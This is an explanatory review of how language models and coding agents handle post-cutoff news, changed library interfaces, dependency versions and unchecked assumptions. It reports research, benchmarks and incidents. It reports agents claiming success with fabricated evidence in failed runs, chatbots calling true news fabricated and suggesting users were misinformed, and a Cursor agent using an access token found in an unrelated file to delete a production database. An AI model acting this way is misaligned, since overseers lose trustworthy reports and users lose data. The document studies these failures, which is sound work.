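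### Deciding to search

In January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots why. According to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude replied that it had no record of the event as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* adds that Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

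The two chatbots had similar gaps in their knowledge, but only one searched before giving a firm answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* argues that training cutoffs cannot fully explain ChatGPT's denial. If they did, its answers would always be out of date, but tests by Columbia University's Tow Center found that they were not always so.

Chatbots do much better when they have the date and a working search tool. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, a model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from new articles on each of six regional BBC News services, in six languages. The 2,100 questions each asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. The prompts included the current date.

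Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 did best, answering 95% to 96% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 89–97% with search to 51–61% without it. Even the lower range is well above the 20% expected from random guessing. Because the events took place after the models' cutoffs, the answer options must have helped the models guess. On one day's questions, average accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them.

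Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the chatbots tested, sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same topic with different details. For instance, the BBC's Hindi service gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot found English-language sources that gave it as 10% to 12%. Only 8.2% of the errors came from a chatbot overriding what it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, and 1.8% came from outdated information or confusion about dates. Together, these two causes account for about 1.2% of all the answers in the study. All three models agreed on the cause of only about half of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

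### Searching for confirmation

A search agent may also use the web mainly to confirm an answer it already has. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this with BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions from OpenAI. Each model had four attempts at each question without tools, and passed if at least one was right. MiniMax M2.5 passed 44.5% of the questions this way, so a high score on BrowseComp doesn't necessarily show skill at searching.

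In the next experiment, agents could search a fixed collection of documents, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The six models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers concluded that the agents relied on searches to confirm their guesses and did badly when they found no confirmation.

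The result also has an explanation that is less critical of the agent. If a remembered answer is out of date, an agent is right to drop it when it can't find support for it. In this test the remembered answers were often correct, so dropping them lowered the score.

The agents' search histories provide more direct evidence. In over half of the queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning rather than an earlier search result. This is not a mistake in itself, since human researchers also search for things they suspect. But when a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

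The researchers then wrote 335 new questions to reduce the role of memory. Each one depends on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a minor sports result or a newly published software flaw. The final answer can be older. For example, one question starts from a security flaw published in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool (2020). Without search, every model scored below 2%. The table shows scores with search for eight of the 11 models, averaged over four attempts.

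| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. People who could use only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder for humans. Much of the models' advantage on BrowseComp therefore probably came from what they already knew. But eight of the 11 models still did better than the people on the new questions, so those models can also find facts they did not learn in training.

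The new questions will lose their value as a test of search as newer models learn the facts behind them. The researchers published them in May 2026, and some models now have training data from June 2026. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the open model it describes also tends to rely on its own knowledge instead of searching, and attributes the model's poor results on open-ended research tasks partly to this.

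### Rejecting true reports

A model can also reject correct information that it has found or that the user has given it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it called them fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it could look up current information.

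Telling a model the date does not always make it recognise that its learned facts are out of date. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the released model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated the date as in the future and the newsletter as fiction, partly because the text mentioned GPT-5, which it took to be an invented model.

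The problem continued in 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February post, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it called the news reports it had found signs of "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it took the date in the prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it.

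When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it also suggested that the user might have been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation on social media, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. A few days later, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. ChatGPT made a false claim about the recent award and then stuck to it, as Earp describes in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026). The most recent case is from *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, which reproduces a conversation from around April in which ChatGPT still disputed Maduro's capture.

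Some scepticism toward surprising reports is reasonable, and Bayes' rule gives a way to see when it goes too far. The rule multiplies the odds that an event is real before a report by how much likelier the report would be if the event were real:

$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{not real})}.$$

Suppose the odds that the event is real start at 1 to 1,000, and a news article about it is 50 times likelier to appear if it is real. One article raises the odds to 1 to 20, and a second, independent article raises them to 2.5 to 1. But if the alternative is that someone made up all the search results, they could have made up two articles as easily as one. The articles are then about as likely to appear whether or not the event is real, so the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000 however many the model reads. Language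 models may not calculate anything like this, but the example shows why Karpathy's extra articles and images might have had so little effect.

These cases don't show how often models reject true reports, because people rarely write about a chatbot accepting the news. The BBC study is a better guide to frequency. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of the study's questions correctly in the same month that it described real news as possible satire, so its strange reasoning may seldom lead to a wrong answer. But the questions presupposed that the events had happened and asked only about details, so a model could have treated an event as fictional and still chosen the right option.

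Training a model to believe everything it reads would cause other errors. Suzgun and colleagues also wrote questions that changed a detail of a real news event. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. A model needs to accept surprising reports from reliable sources without accepting every error in a user's question.

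One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested teaching models during training that people will use them months after their training data ends, and that the news will then look surprising. This would address a problem that stating the date does not solve, since Gemini 3 had the correct date in its prompt but thought it was part of a test. None of these studies tested the suggestion.

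## Writing code for library versions that have been replaced

Software libraries, like news, change after a model's training cutoff. A library is a collection of ready-made code, and its interface consists of the names and arguments through which other programs use it. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, once had a function that counted how many numbers fall into each of several intervals:

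```python
import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 5], bins=2)
```

SciPy's maintainers have removed that name and direct users to the equivalent function in NumPy, a related library:

```python
import numpy
counts, edges = numpy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 5], bins=2)
```

The new call finds three numbers in the lower interval and one in the upper. The old call raises an error on a current version of SciPy. Maintainers often deprecate a function before removing it, which means the function still works but they advise against using it.

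### Many versions in one set of weights

When maintainers replace a function, existing code still contains the old call, so at first the old call is much more common in public code than the new one. The replacement can later become more common. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) counted 9,022 uses of deprecated functions in open-source projects and 19,103 uses of their replacements, so deprecated calls made up about a third of the total. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that models from before 2025 produced deprecated calls at a similar rate, 25% to 38%. Next-token training would tend to produce such a match.

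A model could still choose correctly if it had learned which version each call belongs to, but the code containing a call rarely mentions the version because Python projects usually list library versions in a separate file. Many projects also stay on old versions for years. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 version lists and found that many projects were well behind the latest release. People therefore keep writing new code with old calls, which are correct in those projects.

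Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on functions that maintainers had added, removed or changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. Part of this gap may exist because recently added functions appear in less training text than functions that have existed for a decade.

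In one task, the models had to fill in a missing function call. Describing what the function does, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number changed some of their answers but did not improve accuracy further. When the models had to list a function's arguments from memory, typically 6% to 14% of their answers fitted a different version.

A single program can also mix code for old and current versions of a library. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program that uses LangChain, a fast-changing library for building applications on language models, to answer questions about a PDF. Three of the lines that import LangChain components no longer worked. One imported the PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, although it is now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`.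 Another line imported a different component from its correct current location.

### When the documentation contradicts the weights

Developers can put the new documentation into the prompt, but the model's weights may still make the old call more likely. This disagreement between the prompt and the weights is called a knowledge conflict. For example, the prompt may contain `numpy.histogram` while the model's training makes `scipy.histogram` a likely continuation.

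Ashik and colleagues tested how 11 models handle such cases. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after the models' cutoffs. Maintainers had removed or deprecated 45 functions, modified 128 and added 97. For each change, a model had to write a short example that used the updated function. The researchers checked whether the example used the change at all and, if it did, ran it on the new version of the library.

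When the prompt only briefly described the change, the code adopted it in 74.64% of the examples, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, the code adopted the change in 92.87% of the examples, and 66.36% of those ran. Of all 2,970 examples, the share that both adopted the change and ran was about 34% with the description alone and about 58% with full documentation.

Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of the examples that adopted a modification ran, compared with 77% for removals and 64% for additions. One likely reason is that a modified function often keeps its name and changes only an argument, so the familiar call still looks right.

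In another test, the prompt told the models to reason about the documentation first and then check their code against it. With this prompt, 74% of adopting examples ran, up from 66%. Most of the gain came from the check, which the models did by reading their code because they could not run it.

Even with these checks, 976 examples failed. In 195 of them, the model had not adopted the change, and another model sorted these failures by type:

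- 42.1% ignored the change.
- 16.4% used only the old interface.
- 12.3% mixed the old and new interfaces.
- The rest included functions that the model had invented.

In the other 781, the model had adopted the change but the code did not run. Of these failures, 47.9% were unrelated to the change, and many of those were syntax errors. Wrong arguments caused 26.6%, and wrong assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%.

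The models therefore used the old interface outright in only 32 of the 976 failures, far too few to conclude that most failures came from old habits overriding the documentation. Old knowledge probably contributed to more than those 32. For example, when GPT-4o mini had to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, it called the older `unique` instead, but the study counted this as ignoring the change. Some of the wrong arguments may also come from earlier versions. But many of the models simply had trouble writing working code. All 11 models are now old, and all except GPT-4o mini were open models with at most 34 billion parameters.

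### Adapting a model to a stated environment

Ashik and colleagues gave each model the right page of documentation. But a real project can depend on dozens of libraries, and the developer may not know which page matters. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of libraries with exact versions and tested whether the models' code worked with those versions. Some tasks required writing new code, and others required converting working code from one set of versions to another.

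They compared three ways of adapting Llama-3.1-8B. The first, retrieval, searches for documentation and examples that match the listed versions and adds them to the prompt. The second trains several small sets of extra weights, called experts, on different groups of library versions and activates the ones that seem to fit. The third stores attention keys and values from earlier work with particular versions and loads them into the model's calculation. The table shows the percentage of tasks where the code passed every test. The strict columns cover smaller sets of 82 tasks, where code passes only if it uses no deprecated functions.

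| Method | New code | Converted code | New code, strict | Converted code, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 14.6 | 42.5 | 22.0 | 42.7 |
| Retrieval | 15.2 | 44.0 | 24.4 | 43.9 |
| Experts | 14.9 | 43.4 | 26.8 | 50.0 |
| Stored keys and values | 15.2 | 48.2 | 23.2 | 45.1 |

For new code, the best methods solved only two more tasks out of 335. Stored keys and values helped more with conversion, solving 19 more tasks out of 334. The experts were best at avoiding deprecated functions, but they sometimes failed when the software activated the wrong expert. In one case, the software chose an expert for version 1.1.3 of a library when the project used 1.12.0, and the resulting code had the wrong arguments.

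Retrieval may have helped less here than documentation did in Ashik and colleagues' test because the search did not always find what the task needed. It could also mislead the model. When one task asked for skewness and kurtosis, the model calculated skewness twice, probably because it copied a retrieved example. The choice of model mattered more than any of these methods. Without any adaptation, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, solved 23.9% of the tasks for new code and 66.2% of the conversions.

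### Agents that can look things up

Current coding agents can open documentation, run their code and correct it when it fails. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a January 2026 test with Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. The tasks required version 16 features that were too new to be in the models' training data.

Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tasks. Vercel then provided the documentation as a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. In 56% of cases the agent never opened it, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Explicitly telling the agent to use the skill raised the rate to 79%. The rate reached 100% when the harness always included an index of the documentation in the context, showing the agent which file to read. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 19 tasks, so each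 one counts for about five percentage points.

Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, explain that Google's models lack information about themselves and about changes made after training to the software for using them. According to Google (2026), a skill that supplied current documentation raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on coding tasks from 28.2% to 96.6%. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* gives the number of tasks as 117 and reports that older Gemini models benefited far less.

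Newer agents do much better. Next.js maintainers publish results on their tasks with and without bundled documentation, most recently for models from autumn 2026.

| Agent's model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
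| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) | 57% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (April 2026) | 36% | 64% |

These figures overstate how reliably the agents succeed, because a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 94% of the tasks ($1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$). The comparison with the April models also exaggerates the progress, because tasks added since a model's last run count as failures for that model.

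The results do not show why the newer agents improved. The agents may look things up more often, or they may have learned version 16 in training. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, was trained on data from months after Vercel's test. A perfect score without documentation is therefore weak evidence of how well the same agent would handle an interface that appeared after its training cutoff.

*AI Agent Evaluations* from Nuxt, another website framework, also reports how often agents succeed on the first attempt. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 97% of tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra on 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 75%. These tasks cover Nuxt in general, not just recent changes.

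For popular frameworks with good documentation, the strongest agents rarely write outdated code when they have the documentation. Cheaper models still fail more often, especially without it. There is much less evidence for less popular libraries and for interfaces newer than the model.

### Getting the agent to open the documentation

As with news, an agent first has to recognise that it needs to look something up. Cipollone and colleagues argue that outdated knowledge often goes unnoticed. A model that has not learned about a new function may use an older one that still runs, so the agent gets no error message to prompt a search.

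*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) studied 557 real coding sessions and found that agents rarely opened reference documentation for an interface. This documentation accounted for 1.3% of their interactions with documentation files, while instruction files and working notes written for or by agents accounted for 60.5%. Only 7.5% of interactions with documentation files followed a failure. The study could not observe agents visiting websites or reading explanations inside the source code, so they may have looked up interfaces more often than these figures suggest.

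Guidance can help less when the agent has to decide whether to read it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, tested rules that maintainers had added to skills, such as an instruction to run a certain command. When four agents had to decide whether to open the skill, they kept about 51% of the improvement they had shown when the full text was in the prompt. The loss came from the three open models, which kept about 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved equally in both conditions.

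The wording of an instruction can matter too. A Next.js change reproduced by SemanticDiff describes a test in which agents had to log every request to a website. In version 16, this code belongs in `proxy.ts`, but agents created the older `middleware.ts`. When told to prefer retrieval over knowledge from training, they had a pass rate of 0%. When told that what they remembered about Next.js was wrong for this project, they passed all six runs. Six runs are too few to establish how large the effect is.

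Since version 16.2, the Next.js package has included its full documentation, so the agent has a copy that matches the installed version. From version 16.3, the development software also adds a warning that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" to the project's instruction file, according to Next.js.

A harness can also retrieve documentation without being asked. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that identifies the libraries a task needs, fetches their documentation, compiles the model's code, and returns any errors to the model. On 300 tasks with fast-changing libraries, the system reduced library-related errors by 38.1% to 54.6% in five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the errors remained, although these models are no longer the best available.

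Some of these errors have causes other than outdated knowledge. In an earlier study, Majdoub and colleagues examined 100 programs written by Mistral and DeepSeek models and found 228 import errors, only 17 of which they labelled as deprecated imports. The largest group, 93 errors, had the wrong path to a real component, which could be an old path or a wrong guess. In another 79, the model left out a necessary import.

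### Choosing which version to install

A model may also choose the library version itself, and that choice can be outdated even if the code is correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. The models gave a version for 27% to 95% of libraries when asked to put a version number beside each imported library, but for only 6% to 59% when asked for a separate list of requirements.

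The models mostly chose a few popular releases that were 9 to 31 months older than the models' training cutoffs. Older releases probably appear more often in the training data. One model chose version 41.0.3 of the encryption library `cryptography`. That version installs normally but has seven known security flaws.

In 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks for which a model gave versions, at least one version had a publicly catalogued flaw. Between 63% and 75% of those versions had a flaw rated high or critical. A flaw in a library doesn't necessarily make a program vulnerable, because the program may never use the affected part. The models' cutoffs cannot explain most of these choices, because in 72% to 91% of cases the flaw had become public before the model's cutoff.

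Many of the chosen versions were also incompatible with the code or could not be installed. With version numbers beside the imports, only 20% to 63% passed a check that the library installed and its interface matched the code. When the researchers ran tests, 6% to 49% passed. The older releases often worked with older versions of Python but not with recent ones. A separate experiment confirmed that the choice of version caused the installation failures, not errors in the code.

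Asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version limits from an outside source substantially reduced both security flaws and compatibility failures. Software can look up current releases and known flaws in public databases. The latest release is not always the right choice, because an upgrade can break code elsewhere in the project.

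## Acting on assumptions the agent could have checked

A coding agent depends on many facts that aren't in any documentation, such as which directory it is in, what it is allowed to change and which database a password opens. These facts differ from one machine to the next, so the model can't have learned them in training. The agent can usually look them up with a single command, but it may guess instead. Researchers use the term "false premise" for a wrong assumption that an agent acts on without checking.

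### How often a false premise decides the outcome

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks done by typing commands. The study covers seven models, each in three harnesses, on 89 tasks, with 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. In each failed run, the researchers looked for the deciding error, the one that led to the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two human annotators read the whole run and decided the final ones.

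| Deciding error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---:|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Choosing a sound approach but carrying it out wrongly | 8.8% |
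| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In the first five rows, which make up 57.9% of failures, the agent had the information it needed or could have obtained it. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill. The boundary between the two groups is not always clear, because an agent that knows a tool well is less likely to make a wrong assumption about it.

All seven models date from 2025 and solved only 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the harness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Language models sorted 4,787 failed programming requests by cause and attributed 19% to unverified assumptions, the second most common cause.

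That 19% is very uncertain. The first model to label the failures put only 4.4% of them in a group that combined unverified assumptions with three other causes, so most of the 19% came from a later stage of labelling. In an earlier round, two models labelled the same 275 failures and agreed on the cause of only 55%. The tasks also differ from those in Terminal-Bench, so comparing the two counts cannot establish whether false premises have become rarer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that such percentages describe the tasks, systems and permissions in one study, not how often coding agents fail in general.

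### From the error to the first sign of it

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the median failed run lasted 27 steps, but in half of the failed runs the agent had made the deciding error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, typically came around step 16.

Agents usually had little time to recover. In 39% of failed runs, the agent could no longer recover once it had made the deciding error, and the median gap between that error and the point where recovery became impossible was one step. Another 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

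In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a project folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2 it tried to find the repository and move into it:

```sh
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)")
cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

The first line looks for a directory named `.git` and takes the directory that contains it. The second line changes to that directory. Neither printed anything, and GPT-5 took the lack of output as a sign of success, which it usually is with `cd`. But the agent was still in its starting directory, `/app`. The search had probably found nothing. In that case `dirname` returns `.`, the current directory, so `cd` succeeds without changing the directory.

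At step 6 the agent ran Git commands to show the current branch and create a new one, again with no output. Git normally prints a line for each of these commands whether or not it works, so the lack of output was a clue that the agent missed. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote the website's pages. Each step was a sensible continuation of the one before, and all of them succeeded because a program can create files in any directory where it has permission. At step 23 the agent tried to add the finished pages to the repository, and Git reported that `/app` was not one. Running `pwd`, which prints the current directory, at step 3 would have revealed the mistake before the agent wrote any pages.

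In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared` and set who could use it. It began the command with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and got the reply `sudo: not found`. This means only that `sudo` is not installed. The agent concluded that it probably lacked administrator rights, and tried this:

```sh
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
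```

The reply was again `sudo: not found`. The agent then said it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared`. But `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds, so the error message shows that the first command had worked and the directory existed. The same thing happened with a temporary directory, and the agent concluded that it could not create directories there either.

The agent created the directory in its own home directory, which would have been a reasonable compromise if it really had been locked out of both places. It set the group and the access rules correctly and checked the result, but the directory was in the wrong place. That final check also showed that the home directory belonged to `root`, the administrator account. The agent had been running as the administrator all along, and it could have found this out at the start by running `whoami`.

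### What agents do with error messages

Mistakes are common in successful runs too. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the runs that succeeded, and visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in time to recover in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. These last two percentages presumably cover only runs with a signal, since just 74% of successful runs had one.

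This gap does not prove that ignoring signals caused the failures. In a successful run, the agent can respond at any point because recovery stays possible until the end. In a failed run, only responses before the point of no return count, and the first signal often came after that point. In the website run, for example, the clear error message arrived 17 steps too late.

Once a run could no longer be saved, agents gave up quickly in only 18% of cases. In 24%, they spent most of the remaining steps fixing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26% of all failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence at some point, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point when the run could no longer be saved. An agent's report that it has finished a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is done.

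Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judged whether it was already unrecoverable. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it caught only 18% of unrecoverable runs when it knew just the task's name, and 29% when it also had the task's requirements. For false premises, the figures were 15% and 32%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. One likely reason is that a monitor that only reads the transcript cannot run `pwd` or `whoami`, so it often lacks the fact that would show the assumption is false.

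### Building on mistakes that nobody noticed

An error left uncorrected in one task can become a false premise for the next. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works on the code that the earlier requests left behind. Hidden tests check the code after every request. The agent isn't told the results or that it is part of a chain.

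On average, the ten models finished 51% of the chains with all hidden tests passing, but only 39% without making a mistake along the way. Much of this follows from a small, steady error rate that compounds over the chain, as in Mittal's model of long tasks. At GPT-6 Astra's measured error rate per request, 39% of chains should have no mistakes, and 36% had none in its first attempts.

The problem gets worse after the first mistake. The table shows how often several models completed a request, by the number of earlier requests in the chain that were still failing their tests.

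| Model | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

This decline occurs partly because difficult projects have both more mistakes and harder requests. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave three models the same requests twice, once on code with an unnoticed mistake and once on the original developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the requests on the faulty code and 5.6% on the correct code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% on the faulty code and 13.5% on the correct code. Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% on the faulty code and 13.1% on the correct code, a difference that could be due to chance. For at least two of the models, then,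 the unnoticed mistake itself caused many of the failures on the faulty code.

When earlier code had passed every hidden test, models did only about one percentage point worse on their own code than on the developers' code, so the general quality of the agents' code was not the problem.

### Why tests and reviewers miss the errors

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run is almost no evidence that the work is right. Even when the last tests passed, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the new request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, these figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without one.

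Cuadron and Gupta explain that agents test what they wrote rather than what the user asked for. If an agent misunderstands a request, it will probably repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone. The developers' correct code passed these tests only 30% to 56% of the time, so the models had often misjudged what correct code should do.

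Agents sometimes submitted work despite a warning in their own output. In at least 43 of 300 unnoticed failures by five models, the agent's test run had reported a failing test that also failed in the later hidden check.

An agent can also look for evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, short labels that register a function as a command, to a library for command-line programs. The next request, in a new conversation, was to make them work together. The agent searched the project's history for earlier behaviour it should keep, found that the decorators had appeared only in the latest commit, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". But that commit was its own work on the previous request, which had required each decorator to work alone. The agent's change broke that behaviour, although its tests passed.

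When a second agent reviewed code for such errors, it did little better than chance. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and could run code and write tests. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong code and 58% of the correct code, so its verdict carried almost no information. The GPT models were also much more lenient with their own work: each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

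These cases are hard because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already failed to catch the error. Some of the implementations may not be wrong. A model re-examined the doubtful cases among the 4,787 failures and attributed 795, about one in six of all failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. However, for nearly all of the doubtful requests, other attempts had passed the tests.

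Agents did better with a reliable outside check. After a message saying only that verification had failed, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes in one attempt. Restarting the conversation without the message did not help. Sending the message after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but agents broke working features more often during repairs. For two models, a single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

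False alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work was wrong, about 98% of it still passed after the unnecessary repair. A user who suspects a problem can therefore say so without being certain. But the experiment relied on hidden tests that users don't have, so it shows what a perfect check could achieve without showing how to build one.

### Two deleted databases

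When an agent has access to a live system, acting on a false premise can have far worse consequences than a failed test. In a clear example from February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The platform's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a list of the ones it manages in a state file. He had left this file on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the existing services as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

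While the agent was deleting the duplicate services, Grigorev copied over an archive from his old laptop so that it could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates and so could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev agreed, and the command deleted the live database, the network and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a hidden copy and restored the data after 24 hours.

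The agent wrongly assumed that the state file listed only duplicates. That would have been reasonable before it unpacked the archive, but unpacking the archive made the assumption false. Running `terraform state list` would have shown the live database in the file. The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) calls the root cause, had produced only duplicates on its own.

Grigorev shared the assumption and doesn't blame the model. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate and that he had told it not to touch the live services. Neither helped, because both he and the agent were wrong about what the command would delete.

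The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, is the founder's account. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to delete the volume, which held the live database.

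When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than the evidence in the first case, because a model generates such an explanation afterward and it may not describe what produced the action. But it fits the known events. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, confirms that the agent used a token it had found to delete a live volume while trying to fix something unrelated.

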